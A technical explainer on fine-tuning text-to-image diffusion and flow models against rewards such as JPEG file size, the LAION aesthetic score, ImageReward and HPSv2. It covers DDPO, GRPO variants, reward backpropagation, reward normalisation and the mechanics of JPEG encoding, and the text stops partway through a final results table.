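# JPEG File Size, LAION Aesthetic Score, ImageReward and HPSv2 as Training Rewards for Image Generators

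## Training an image generator against a score

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written prompt, such as "a wolf". Its developers first train it on a large collection of captioned images. Since 2023 many researchers have added a further round of training. In this round, a program computes a number, called the reward, from each picture the model generates, and an algorithm adjusts the model to increase the reward.

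Four rewards recur in this research. The crudest is the picture's JPEG file size, which experimenters try to reduce in some runs and increase in others. The LAION aesthetic score, from a non-profit that publishes open image datasets, estimates how highly people would rate a picture's looks. ImageReward and Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) estimate how much people would like a picture as a response to its prompt. The last three are reward models, which are neural networks trained on human ratings or choices to produce a score that serves as the reward.

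### From noise to a picture

Most of the early experiments used a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Call the initial array of random numbers $x_T$ and the finished picture $x_0$. At each step the network takes the current noisy array $x_t$, the prompt $c$ and the step number $t$, and outputs an estimate of the noise still present. From that estimate the sampling program computes where the next, slightly cleaner array should lie. Most samplers then add a little fresh noise, so that each step is a random draw from a Gaussian (a bell curve) around the computed centre:

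$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(x_{t-1};\ \mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mu_\theta$ for the centre and $\sigma_t$ for a spread that depends only on the step number. Fifty steps is common. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the open model behind much of the early work, runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels.

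Developers train such a network by adding a known amount of noise to a real captioned image and penalising the squared error between that noise and the network's estimate of it. The formula comes from a bound on the likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the training images. A model with a low error therefore produces pictures that resemble the captioned pictures it was trained on.

Users mostly want something other than high likelihood. *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (Black, 2023) gives the example of drug design, where a molecule should be as effective as possible, not just plausible. Likelihood is also a poor guide to how a picture looks. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) points out that changes that make the loss track likelihood more strictly often make the images worse. Neither likelihood training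 nor prompting can control a property that captions never mention, such as file size. More generally, *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) notes that developers cannot always write what they want as a loss function, and that building a dataset that embodies it is expensive.

So Black and colleagues replace likelihood with a different goal, the expected reward:

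$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\,c\sim p(c),\ x_0\sim p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}\big[\,r(x_0,c)\,\big]$$

The formula gives the average reward $r$ over many generated pictures, each made for a prompt drawn from a chosen list. Training requires no example images, only the prompts (in these experiments, names of animals) and a program that returns the reward.

The obstacle is that $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$, the probability of a finished picture, can't be computed exactly. Doing so would require adding up the probabilities of infinitely many paths through the intermediate noise that lead to the same picture. The methods below differ mainly in how they deal with this.

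### Reward-weighted regression

The least invasive option keeps the ordinary training procedure and changes the data. The trainer generates a batch of pictures, computes their rewards, and then trains the model on its own output with the usual squared-error loss, multiplying each picture's loss by a weight

$$w(x_0,c)=\tfrac1Z\exp\big(\beta\, r(x_0,c)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly high scorers dominate and $Z$ makes the weights sum to one. A simpler version gives weight one to pictures above a threshold and discards the rest. Black and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures per round and made 400 updates on them before generating again.

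The method relies on two approximations. Weighting a likelihood by exponentiated reward only approximately maximises the reward, and the squared-error loss is only a bound on the likelihood. Both versions did worse than policy gradient on every reward in that paper's comparison. Generating new images more often improved results up to a point, then made them worse.

### Policy gradient

A policy gradient method makes the steps that led to high-reward images more likely, using only the reward's value. The version Black and colleagues introduced has the name denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. Its starting observation is that although the probability of a whole picture is intractable, the probability of each single denoising step is a Gaussian with a known centre and spread, so a program can compute it exactly. DDPO treats the denoising run as a series of decisions. The situation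 at each decision is the prompt, the step number and the current array; the action is the next array; and the reward arrives only once, after the last step. The basic estimator is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\ r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

For a Gaussian, the gradient of the log-probability is proportional to $(x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta)/\sigma_t^2$, the displacement caused by the noise at that step. If the finished image scored well, the update moves the network's computed centre slightly toward where the noise pushed the array, and if the image scored badly, it moves the centre away. Most of those random pushes had nothing to do with the score, and their effects cancel over many pictures. The update uses only the reward's numerical value, so the method works equally well with a neural network's output or a count of bytes.

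The formula holds only for pictures generated with the current weights, which would allow one update per batch. To get several, DDPO multiplies each term by the ratio $\rho_t$ between the step's probability under the new weights and its probability under the weights that generated it. The correction becomes unreliable once the two sets of weights drift apart, so the algorithm clips it, as the widely used method PPO (proximal policy optimization) does. In place of the plain product of ratio and reward, training maximises

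$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$, the advantage, is the reward after the normalisation described further on. Once a good picture's step has become more likely by the factor $1+\epsilon$, pushing it further gains nothing. Black and colleagues needed a very small $\epsilon$ of 0.0001. They generated 256 pictures per round and made four updates on them.

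Stable Diffusion uses guidance, in which the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it at each step, and the sampler combines the two by exaggerating their difference. When Black and colleagues trained only the prediction made with the prompt, results deteriorated quickly after the first round, probably because the exaggeration no longer suited the changed model. Training on the combined prediction fixed this.

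Researchers usually measure how much training a method needs by counting reward queries, because computing the reward is the bottleneck in many applications. One query is one evaluation of the reward on one generated image. DDPO took about four hours to make 50,000 queries on a cluster of Google's TPU chips.

### Policy gradient for flow models

Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, are flow-matching models. Their developers blend a real image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ to get $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t x_1$, and train the network to predict the velocity $x_1-x_0$, which is the direction from image to noise. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards. This procedure is deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. DDPO does not work with this procedure because a deterministic step has no usable probability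 and produces no alternatives.

Two papers of May 2025 removed the obstacle in the same way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, replace the deterministic equation with a random one that adds fresh noise at every step together with a compensating correction. In Flow-GRPO the step reads

$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+\Big[v_\theta+\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\varepsilon$$

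with $v_\theta$ the predicted velocity and $\varepsilon$ the fresh noise. The term with $\sigma_t^2$ is the correction. It keeps the overall distribution of arrays at each moment what it was before, so that the model still produces the same kinds of picture, while each step becomes a Gaussian draw again. The amount of noise needs tuning. With too little, Liu and colleagues found, the reward rises slowly; with too much, the pictures fall apart and training fails.

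Both papers also take over GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method from the training of language models. For each prompt the model generates a group of $G$ pictures, and each picture's advantage is its standing within that group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The clipped objective is otherwise the same as DDPO's. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that every denoising step of a picture receives the same $\hat A_i$, whether or not that step contributed to the result. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists this among the main difficulties of adapting the method from text.

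The two algorithms differ in several choices:

- Flow-GRPO generates its training pictures in 10 steps, although users of the finished model still run 40. The rough pictures rank well enough against each other, and training speeds up more than fourfold. It also includes a KL penalty, on which more below.
- DanceGRPO starts all pictures in a group from the same initial noise, so they differ only through the noise added later. Separate starting noise led to unstable training and over-optimisation in its video experiments. It trains on a subset of the steps, leaves out the KL penalty by default, and handles ordinary diffusion models as well as flow models.

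This family of methods has grown quickly since. *OP-GRPO* (2026), for example, adapts the method to learn from images that an earlier version of the model generated. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the group-based loop as a general procedure for flow models.

### Reward backpropagation

Policy gradient uses one number from each picture, its score. A differentiable reward provides far more information, because its derivative gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the score. Reward backpropagation carries that derivative back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the network's weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol et al., 2023) describes a version called DRaFT, which typically needs far fewer reward queries than policy gradient.

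Differentiating through a chain of 50 network evaluations takes a lot of memory. DRaFT reduces this by recomputing intermediate results when needed and by training only LoRA weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that a layer computes $W_0x+BAx$. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, this means training 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. Because $BA$ contains everything learned in the extra training, a user can later multiply it by a factor below one to weaken the effect, or add the $BA$ matrices from two different rewards.

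Memory was a smaller problem than the gradients, which grow explosively as they pass back through more steps. Training on the full chain did worse than training on a short piece of it. DRaFT-K therefore runs all 50 steps but differentiates through only the last $K$, and $K=1$ used computing time most efficiently. DRaFT-LV refines the $K=1$ case by adding a last-step amount of noise to the finished picture $n$ separate times, denoising each copy in one step, and adding the resulting gradients to the original one. With $n=2$, it learns about twice as fast for roughly 10 per cent more computation. ReFL, a similar method from the ImageReward paper, scores a one-step prediction of the finished picture made from a randomly chosen late step.

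Training through only the last step can change a picture's whole composition, even though composition takes shape much earlier, because every step uses the same weights. Clark and colleagues switched the LoRA weights on for only part of the process and found that pictures changed substantially only when the weights were active for at least 10 to 20 steps. The truncated gradient is still distorted, almost at a right angle to the gradient through more than 30 steps. It worked better in experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

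This method requires a reward that has a derivative. Standard JPEG software doesn't provide one, so anyone who wants to train on file size this way must substitute a related quantity that does. Policy gradient has no such restriction, which Franceschelli and Musolesi describe as a general advantage of reinforcement learning for generative models.

### Normalising the reward

Policy gradient methods almost always adjust the reward before using it. For example, in a run that favours small files, three pictures for one prompt with JPEG files of 60, 80 and 100 kilobytes get rewards of −60, −80 and −100. Subtracting the mean, −80, and dividing by the standard deviation, 16.33, turns these into +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

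Without normalisation, every reward in the run would be negative, and the update would lower the probability of the steps that produced each picture, though least for the smallest file. The update would still point the right way when averaged over enough samples, but it would be very noisy. Normalising separately for each prompt removes another source of noise. If pictures of zebras make larger files than pictures of whales, a shared average would penalise nearly every zebra picture, even those that were compact for a zebra.

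The algorithms obtain the average differently. DPOK, a policy gradient method from the same year as DDPO, trains an extra network to predict the expected reward, while DDPO keeps a running record for each prompt, as *PRDP* (2024) describes. With 100,000 prompts, each one comes up only about five times in a whole run, which is too few for a running record, so DDPO falls back on an average over all prompts. *PRDP* reports that DDPO training on HPSv2 became unstable at that scale and conjectures that the fallback caused this. GRPO avoids this problem by generating the whole comparison group at once.

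Normalisation cancels constant factors in the reward. ByteDance's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.jpeg_compressibility* (2026) divides the file size by 500. The three rewards above become −0.12, −0.16 and −0.20, their standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, and the normalised values are again +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The division therefore has no effect on a policy gradient run that uses this reward alone. Normalisation also scales very small gaps between scores up to full size, which matters for the learned rewards. Constant factors do affect the exponential weighting in reward-weighted regression. At $\beta=0.2$, the 60-kilobyte picture counts about 55 times as much as the 80-kilobyte one on the raw reward, but less than 1 per cent more after division by 500.

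The factor also affects how pictures rank when a trainer adds two rewards before normalising. Suppose the same three pictures have aesthetic scores of 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0. Adding the raw rewards gives −55, −74.5 and −94, so the smallest file scores highest. Dividing the file-size reward by 500 first gives 4.88, 5.34 and 5.80, so the largest file scores highest. To avoid this dependence on arbitrary units, Xue and colleagues normalise each reward separately and add the advantages, which in this example gives a three-way tie. In reward backpropagation, the balance between rewards similarly depends on the sizes of their gradients. For one mixed run, Clark and colleagues multiplied HPSv2 by 2 and the aesthetic score by 0.05, choosing these weights by looking at the pictures.

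### Over-optimisation and diversity collapse

The expected reward $J$ includes only the reward, with no separate term for realism or variety. Generated images stay realistic and varied early in training only because the pretrained model already produces such images and its weights change gradually.

Over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking, is training that keeps raising the reward while the images get worse for their users. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Black and colleagues had no automatic safeguard against it. They chose by eye the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate and took their sample pictures from that version, so the samples show results from a well-chosen stopping point. A less subjective check is a held-out score, which plays no part in training. If the reward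 rises while the held-out score falls, the gain is probably not real. The check is weaker when both scores miss the same flaws.

Diversity collapse means that the trained model produces nearly the same image for different noise or different prompts. The objective allows this because a model that always returned the highest-scoring image for each prompt would maximize $J$. Some rewards are also prompt-blind, meaning that they depend only on the image. With such a reward, a model could maximize $J$ by returning the same image for every prompt.

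The standard countermeasure is a KL penalty, a training term that penalises the model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two Gaussian steps with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. The trainer runs the original model alongside the new one, compares their predictions at a step, and subtracts a multiple of the squared difference from the objective. Trainers choose the multiple by trial and error.

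### The four rewards side by side

CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. It represents an image or a text as a long vector, called its CLIP embedding, and the embeddings of matching images and texts point in similar directions. The LAION aesthetic score is a function of the image's embedding alone. HPSv2 measures how closely the embeddings of the image and the prompt agree, using a version of CLIP further trained on human choices. The table's ranges for the three learned scores are ranges of averages over test prompts, and they include models after reward training.

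| Reward | Input | Uses the prompt? | Human data | Differentiable? | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG file size | The image, saved as a JPEG | No | None | No, though a related substitute is | Kilobytes, with a minus sign when small files are the goal; resolution and JPEG quality set the scale |
| LAION aesthetic score | CLIP embedding of the image | No | 176,000 ratings of images, from 1 to 10 | Yes | 4.9 to 6.2 (Liu and colleagues) |
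| ImageReward | Image and prompt | Yes | Comparisons of images made for the same prompt | Yes | 0.4 to 1.3 (Liu and colleagues); no fixed limits |
| HPSv2 | Image and prompt | Yes | Choices between two images made for the same prompt | Yes | 0.24 to 0.35 (Clark and colleagues) |

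## What the JPEG file-size reward computes

A program computes the file-size reward by saving the generated picture as a JPEG and counting the bytes. The properties of a picture that raise this count are less obvious, because the encoder discards some detail before storing the rest, and its settings determine how much.

ITU (1992), the International Telecommunication Union's standard for the format, leaves several of those settings open. It has no default quantisation or Huffman tables (both explained below), and it treats the choice of colour space as outside its scope. "JPEG file size" can therefore refer to different rewards, depending on the settings. The following description assumes the usual behaviour of libjpeg, the most common encoding library, which uses the example tables in the standard's annex.

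### Colour conversion and chroma subsampling

The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value, $Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$, and two colour values that record how far blue and red depart from that brightness. It then halves the width and height of the two colour arrays by averaging each 2 by 2 square of values, a step called chroma subsampling. This reduces a 512 by 512 picture from 786,432 numbers to 393,216, made up of one full-resolution brightness array and two 256 by 256 colour arrays.

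Fine detail in brightness therefore makes a file larger, while fine detail in colour often doesn't. If neighbouring pixels alternate between a red and a green of the same brightness, the averaging turns the pattern into one uniform colour, and the file is no larger than that of a plain picture. The averaging leaves the same pattern in light and dark grey unchanged.

### Blocks and the discrete cosine transform

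Next the encoder cuts each array into blocks of 8 by 8 values and subtracts 128 from every value, so that mid-grey becomes zero. It applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block:

$$S_{vu}=\tfrac14\,C_uC_v\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}s_{yx}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here $s_{yx}$ is the shifted value in row $y$ and column $x$, and $C_u$ and $C_v$ equal $1/\sqrt2$ when their index is zero and 1 otherwise. The result is 64 coefficients, of which $S_{00}$, the DC coefficient, is eight times the block's average. The other 63 are the AC coefficients. Each measures how strongly the block contains a wave pattern with $u$ half-cycles across and $v$ half-cycles down.

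The transform turns 64 numbers into 64 other numbers, so it saves no space by itself, but it separates smooth content from fine content. In a patch of clear sky, only the DC coefficient and the coefficients of a few slow waves differ much from zero, while in fur or gravel, the coefficients of many fast waves do too.

### Quantisation

The encoder then divides each coefficient by an entry of a quantisation table and rounds to the nearest whole number:

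$$Sq_{vu}=\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{S_{vu}}{Q_{vu}}\right)$$

A coefficient smaller than half its table entry becomes zero. In the standard's example table for brightness, the entry is 16 for the DC coefficient and 99 for the highest-frequency wave in both directions, so fine detail is kept only if it is strong. ITU says these values came from experiments on what viewers can see. The table therefore gives the reward a little information about human vision, even though the reward uses no ratings of pictures.

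Software usually offers a quality setting that scales the table. At quality 50, libjpeg uses the example values unchanged. At quality 95, it multiplies them by one tenth and rounds, so 16 becomes 2 and 99 becomes 10. According to the standard, halving the example values is usually enough to make the stored picture nearly indistinguishable from the original. The values at quality 95 are about one fifth of those halved values. Much of what the encoder stores at this setting is detail that nobody would miss, and the reward counts those bytes too.

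To see how large this effect is, suppose every pixel has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels. The DCT preserves the size of such noise, so each coefficient also has noise with a standard deviation of 5. Where the table entry is 99, the noise would have to exceed 49.5 to round to a nonzero value, which practically never happens. Where the entry is 10, it only has to exceed 5, which happens in about one coefficient in three.

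### Run-length and Huffman coding

The block now contains only whole numbers, most of them zero. The encoder stores the DC value as its difference from the previous block's DC value. If two flat neighbouring blocks have the same shade, the difference takes 2 bits to store. If their shades differ by 10 grey levels, the quantised difference at quality 95 is 40, which takes 10 bits.

For the AC coefficients, the encoder reads the block along a zigzag path from slow waves to fast ones, so that the zeros tend to collect at the end. Each non-zero value produces a symbol made of two numbers: how many zeros came just before it, and how many bits the value itself needs. Huffman coding gives common symbols short bit patterns and rare symbols long ones. With the standard's example table for brightness:

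- A value of 1 directly after another non-zero value costs 3 bits, made up of a 2-bit code and one bit for the value.
- A value of 8 in the same position costs 8 bits.
- A value of 1 after nine zeros costs 10 bits.
- Each full run of 16 zeros before a later non-zero value costs 11 bits.
- A 4-bit code ends the block once only zeros are left.

The number of surviving coefficients therefore affects the file size more than their strength does. A coefficient of 1 takes 3 bits and a coefficient of 8 takes 8 bits, while eight separate coefficients of 1 take 24 bits even in the most favourable positions. The example codes are based on average statistics from a large set of images, so a block with an unusual pattern needs longer codes than a typical one.

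### A flat block and a checkerboard

Two grey blocks illustrate the difference. In the first, all 64 pixels have the value 128. In the second, the pixels alternate between 118 and 138 in a chessboard pattern, so the average is also 128. In this example, the block before each of them has the same average.

Every coefficient of the flat block is zero. The encoder writes 2 bits for an unchanged DC value and 4 bits to end the block, 6 bits in all. A flat block of any other shade of grey would also take 6 bits, as long as the previous block had the same shade.

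The checkerboard also has a DC coefficient of zero. For a pattern that departs from its average by $a$ grey levels, the formula above reduces to

$$S_{vu}=\frac{a}{4\cos(u\pi/16)\cos(v\pi/16)}\qquad\text{for odd }u\text{ and }v,$$

and to zero when either index is even. The pattern alternates faster than the fastest wave available in the DCT, so no single coefficient can represent it. With $a=10$ the sixteen non-zero coefficients, and their values after quantisation at quality 95, are as follows (rows $v=1,3,5,7$, columns $u=1,3,5,7$):

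$$\begin{pmatrix}2.6&3.1&4.6&13.1\\3.1&3.6&5.4&15.4\\4.6&5.4&8.1&23.1\\13.1&15.4&23.1&65.7\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1&2\\2&1&1&3\\1&1&1&3\\1&2&2&7\end{pmatrix}$$

All sixteen values remain non-zero. They are scattered among zeros along the zigzag path, which makes their codes longer. The final 7, for instance, follows two zeros and takes 13 bits. Together the sixteen values take 137 bits, and the unchanged DC value adds 2. The encoder omits the end-of-block code because the last position on the path is non-zero. The total is 139 bits, about 23 times as many as the flat block needs.

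The table adds a fainter checkerboard, with pixels of 125 and 131, and compares two quality settings.

| Block | Bits at quality 50 | Bits at quality 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, all pixels 128 | 6 | 6 |
| Faint checkerboard, 125 and 131 | 6 | 71 |
| Stronger checkerboard, 118 and 138 | 52 | 139 |

At quality 50 the encoder removes the faint pattern completely, so the block takes no more bits than a flat one. At quality 95 six of the pattern's coefficients remain nonzero, and the block takes almost twelve times as many bits as a flat one. The stronger pattern has more than three times the contrast of the faint one but takes only twice as many bits. At quality 50 only one of its coefficients remains nonzero, a 1 in the last position, and nearly all of the pattern's 52 bits record the 62 zeros before it.

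A 512 by 512 picture contains 4,096 brightness blocks. The brightness data take up about 3 kilobytes if all the blocks are flat and the same shade, and at least 71 kilobytes if they all contain the stronger checkerboard. Random noise of similar strength would take up even more space, because it spreads over all 63 AC coefficients instead of sixteen.

### The reward code

VeRL-Omni, a training library from ByteDance, contains a short implementation of this reward adapted from the public code for DDPO. The function receives a batch of images with pixel values between 0 and 1. It multiplies the values by 255, rounds them to whole numbers and limits them to the range 0 to 255. It then saves each image as a JPEG in memory at quality 95, counts the bytes and divides by 1,000. The function also receives the prompts but never uses them.

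The resulting number, the file size in kilobytes, is the incompressibility reward. The compressibility reward is its negative divided by 500:

$$r_{\text{incomp}}=\frac{\text{bytes}}{1000},\qquad r_{\text{comp}}=-\frac{\text{bytes}}{500{,}000}$$

A 100-kilobyte picture gets an incompressibility reward of 100 and a compressibility reward of −0.2. If training shrinks the file to 90 kilobytes, the incompressibility reward falls to 90 and the compressibility reward rises to −0.18. The two rewards rank pictures in opposite orders, but their scales differ by a factor of 500, so a plotted curve is hard to interpret unless its caption gives the unit.

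The count covers the whole file, including a header of roughly 600 bytes that holds the tables. The header is nearly the same size for every picture, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it does keep the reward from reaching zero. With the usual settings, even a blank picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes about 4.7 kilobytes, which gives a compressibility reward of about −0.009.

The library's general scoring function always uses the compressibility version. It also accepts video and encodes each frame as a separate picture, so repetition between frames does not raise the reward, even in a clip where nothing moves.

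### Why resolution and quality must stay fixed

Black and colleagues fix the resolution at 512 by 512 so that a picture's file size depends only on its compressibility. Otherwise, the number of pixels would dominate the reward. A blank picture at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has four times as many blocks as one at 512 by 512, and its file is about 17 kilobytes instead of 4.7. A trainer who mixed the two sizes in one batch would reward some pictures merely for having fewer pixels. For the same reason, file sizes from experiments at different resolutions can't be compared directly.

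The encoder's quality setting matters just as much, and implementations differ. DRLX's *Reward Modelling*, the documentation of a library for training image generators by reinforcement learning, lists JPEG compressibility among its "toy rewards". Its reward class has a default quality of 10, although the encoding function inside that class has a default of 95. At quality 10, libjpeg multiplies the example table by five, up to a maximum of 255, so both checkerboards above would take 6 bits per block, the same as flat grey. Removing faint texture therefore doesn't improve a model's reward at quality 10, though it improves it a great deal at quality 95.

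### A differentiable substitute

JPEG file size doesn't suit reward backpropagation because its derivative with respect to the pixel values is zero almost everywhere. A tiny change to one pixel usually leaves every rounded coefficient, and therefore the file size, unchanged. Occasionally the change pushes a coefficient across a rounding boundary, and the number of coded bits jumps.

For DRaFT, Clark and colleagues use a different quantity. They rewrote JPEG compression and decompression in JAX, a numerical library that computes derivatives automatically, and defined the reward as

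$$r(x_0)=-\big\lVert x_0-\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{comp}(x_0))\big\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{comp}$ compresses the picture and $\mathrm{dec}$ decompresses it. The reward is highest when the picture comes back from compression unchanged. They kept the compression ratio fixed at 4 to 1. An ordinary encoder at quality 95 fixes the precision and lets the size vary, whereas this reward fixes the compression and measures the damage. For the incompressibility task they reversed the sign.

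The error between an image and its decompressed version has a useful derivative even where rounding does not. When the original changes without crossing a rounding boundary, the decompressed version stays constant, so the distance between the two images changes smoothly. Moving the original toward the decompressed version reduces the error.

Simple pictures score better than noisy ones on both measures. But the measures can rank pictures differently, because squared error grows with the square of the contrast, while the number of bits grows much more slowly. Suppose picture A has the faint checkerboard in every block, and picture B has the stronger checkerboard in a quarter of its blocks and flat grey in the rest. At quality 95, A takes 71 bits per block and B about 39 on average, so B gets the higher file-size reward. If the compressor in the DRaFT-style reward is coarse enough to erase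 both patterns, the mean squared error is 9 for A and 25 for B (a quarter of 100), so A gets the higher distortion reward.

The measures also differ on a mosaic of flat tiles that line up exactly with the 8 by 8 blocks, each tile 10 grey levels lighter or darker than the one before it. Compression barely alters this picture, so its error is close to zero, like that of a blank one, but its file is larger because each brightness block takes 14 bits instead of 6. More generally, once a picture is so simple that compression barely alters it, simplifying it further does little to raise the distortion reward but keeps reducing the byte count until the picture is blank.

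Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on this reward for 2,000 updates with four pictures each, which took around an hour and a half on four Google TPU chips. The model trained for compressibility produced plain, single-colour backgrounds and smooth subjects with little fine detail. With the reward's sign reversed, the model filled both subjects and backgrounds with intricate detail. Longer training in that direction led to over-optimisation. Strong fine texture covered the pictures, the subjects became harder to recognise, and an octopus had more than eight arms. One would expect the same changes from a reward on actual file size. The published results are sample pictures without file sizes, so they don't show how many bytes the substitute reward saved or added.

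## JPEG file size as a controlled test of training methods

Black and colleagues used the file-size reward to compare training algorithms, and most later work with it has the same purpose.

### The DDPO experiment

The base model was Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each prompt named an animal chosen uniformly at random from the 398 animals among the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Every picture took 50 denoising steps. Training changed only the denoising network, not the text encoder or the decoder that produces the pixels.

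Black and colleagues compared DDPO, with and without the clipped probability ratio, with both versions of reward-weighted regression. The threshold version kept the top tenth of the pictures for each animal, two or three out of about 25. Each run lasted for about 50,000 reward queries, which works out as follows:

| Algorithm | Pictures per round | Updates per round | Rounds in 50,000 queries | Updates in 50,000 queries |
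|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, basic gradient | 256 | 1 | 195 | 195 |
| DDPO, with probability ratio | 256 | 4 | 195 | 780 |
| Reward-weighted regression, exponential weights | 10,000 | 400 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Reward-weighted regression, top tenth only | 10,000 | 400 | 5 | 2,000 |

For the same number of queries, both versions of DDPO reached higher rewards than both versions of reward-weighted regression, whether the goal was small files or large ones. DDPO with four updates per batch scored slightly higher than DDPO with one, probably because of the extra updates. The two versions of reward-weighted regression did about equally well, so Black and colleagues preferred the one that discards most pictures, which is simpler and needs less computation.

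DDPO has a different objective from reward-weighted regression and also generates new pictures far more often. Black and colleagues varied how often reward-weighted regression generated new pictures, but its results didn't match DDPO's at any setting, so fresher data can't explain the whole gap.

The comparison ranked the algorithms by reward alone. In the large-file task, a picture of pure noise scores higher than a detailed picture of a wolf. The ranking therefore shows which algorithm gets the most reward out of a given number of queries, but not which one produces the best pictures.

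### What the trained models produced

The model trained for small files removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained, as expected, since flat blocks take few bytes to encode. The model trained for large files added high-frequency noise and sharp edges. As its training continued, the animals disappeared and it eventually produced only noise.

The small-file effect appears well before 50,000 queries. The model card for *ddpo-compressibility*, a publicly available set of trained weights, lists 60 training rounds of 256 pictures, or 15,360 queries. The prompts were the same 398 animals, and according to the card, the effect carries over to some other prompts.

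Black and colleagues reported these results as curves and sample pictures. Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) give average file sizes for DDPO in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*. They repeated both tasks on a model that generates faces at 256 by 256 pixels without a prompt. DDPO reduced the average file size from 17.26 to 5.30 kilobytes in one task and increased it to 21.59 kilobytes in the other. With the usual encoder settings, a blank picture of the same dimensions would take about 1.6 kilobytes, so the small-file model had not reached the minimum. Its faces had become darker but still differed from one another.

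The increase to 21.59 kilobytes doesn't show the limit of what DDPO can do, because Barceló and colleagues trained it to a target reward and stopped early, while training was still stable. Their own method, which applies DDPO to selected stretches of the denoising process to preserve variety, reached 38.77 kilobytes from the same starting model. Because they stopped DDPO early, the difference is weak evidence that their method is the stronger optimiser.

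### The argument for file size as a test

Black and colleagues give part of the argument themselves. They start with file size and the aesthetic score because these tasks separate the effectiveness of the training method from questions about the more complicated reward they introduce later. The rest follows from how the reward works. In full, the argument runs:

1. The score is exact. It is the size of the file, whereas a reward model's output is an estimate of what people would prefer.
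2. It is cheap and deterministic. Saving the same picture twice with the same software and settings gives the same number.
3. It requires no human ratings, so it contains no rater's mistakes or tastes.
4. Captions rarely mention file size, so a user can't ask for a particular size in a prompt.
5. Reversing the sign produces a second task with the opposite goal.
6. People can see success in the pictures, as missing backgrounds in one task and dense texture in the other.
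7. Therefore, when training fails to raise the reward, the optimiser is at fault and not a faulty reward model.

Measuring JPEG file size takes far less computation than running a large model to score images. An ordinary processor can save a JPEG in milliseconds. For another task in the same paper, Black and colleagues needed a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to describe every generated picture. They ran it on a separate machine with eight high-end graphics processors.

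Premise 4 needs a qualification, because a prompt can influence file size even though it can't specify a number of kilobytes. Captions mention backgrounds, so "a wolf on a plain white background" would probably give a smaller file than "a wolf". A model that has learned only to remove backgrounds has therefore learned something a user could have requested in words. The premise is safer for the large-file task, since few captions describe high-frequency noise.

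The conclusion also holds only if "optimiser" includes settings such as the learning rate. An exact reward rules out errors in the reward as the cause of a failed run, but the cause could still be either the algorithm or its tuning. In a separate experiment with ImageReward, Black and colleagues trained small LoRA matrices instead of the full network, and they had to raise the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0003 to get comparable performance. Someone who tried LoRA only at the lower rate might have concluded that DDPO was a weak algorithm.

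### Why the reversed sign matters

The usefulness of premise 5 is clearest in an experiment where some methods failed. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow*, trained generators that turn noise into a picture in a single step. DDPO can't train such a model because there is no series of denoising steps to adjust. They compared four methods that need only the reward's value:

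- Supervised fine-tuning trains on the highest-scoring pictures in each batch.
- Reward-weighted regression works as described above.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of pictures and makes the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other.
- Their own method moves the model in small steps toward a distribution in which each picture's original probability is multiplied by $\exp(\beta r)$, and it penalises each step by how far the pictures move.

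The table combines their average file sizes with those of Barceló and colleagues. All sizes are in kilobytes.

| Generator and method | Before training | Trained for small files | Trained for large files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256 by 256 (Barceló and colleagues) | | | |
| DDPO | 17.26 | 5.30 | 21.59 |
| Their own method | 17.26 | 5.20 | 38.77 |
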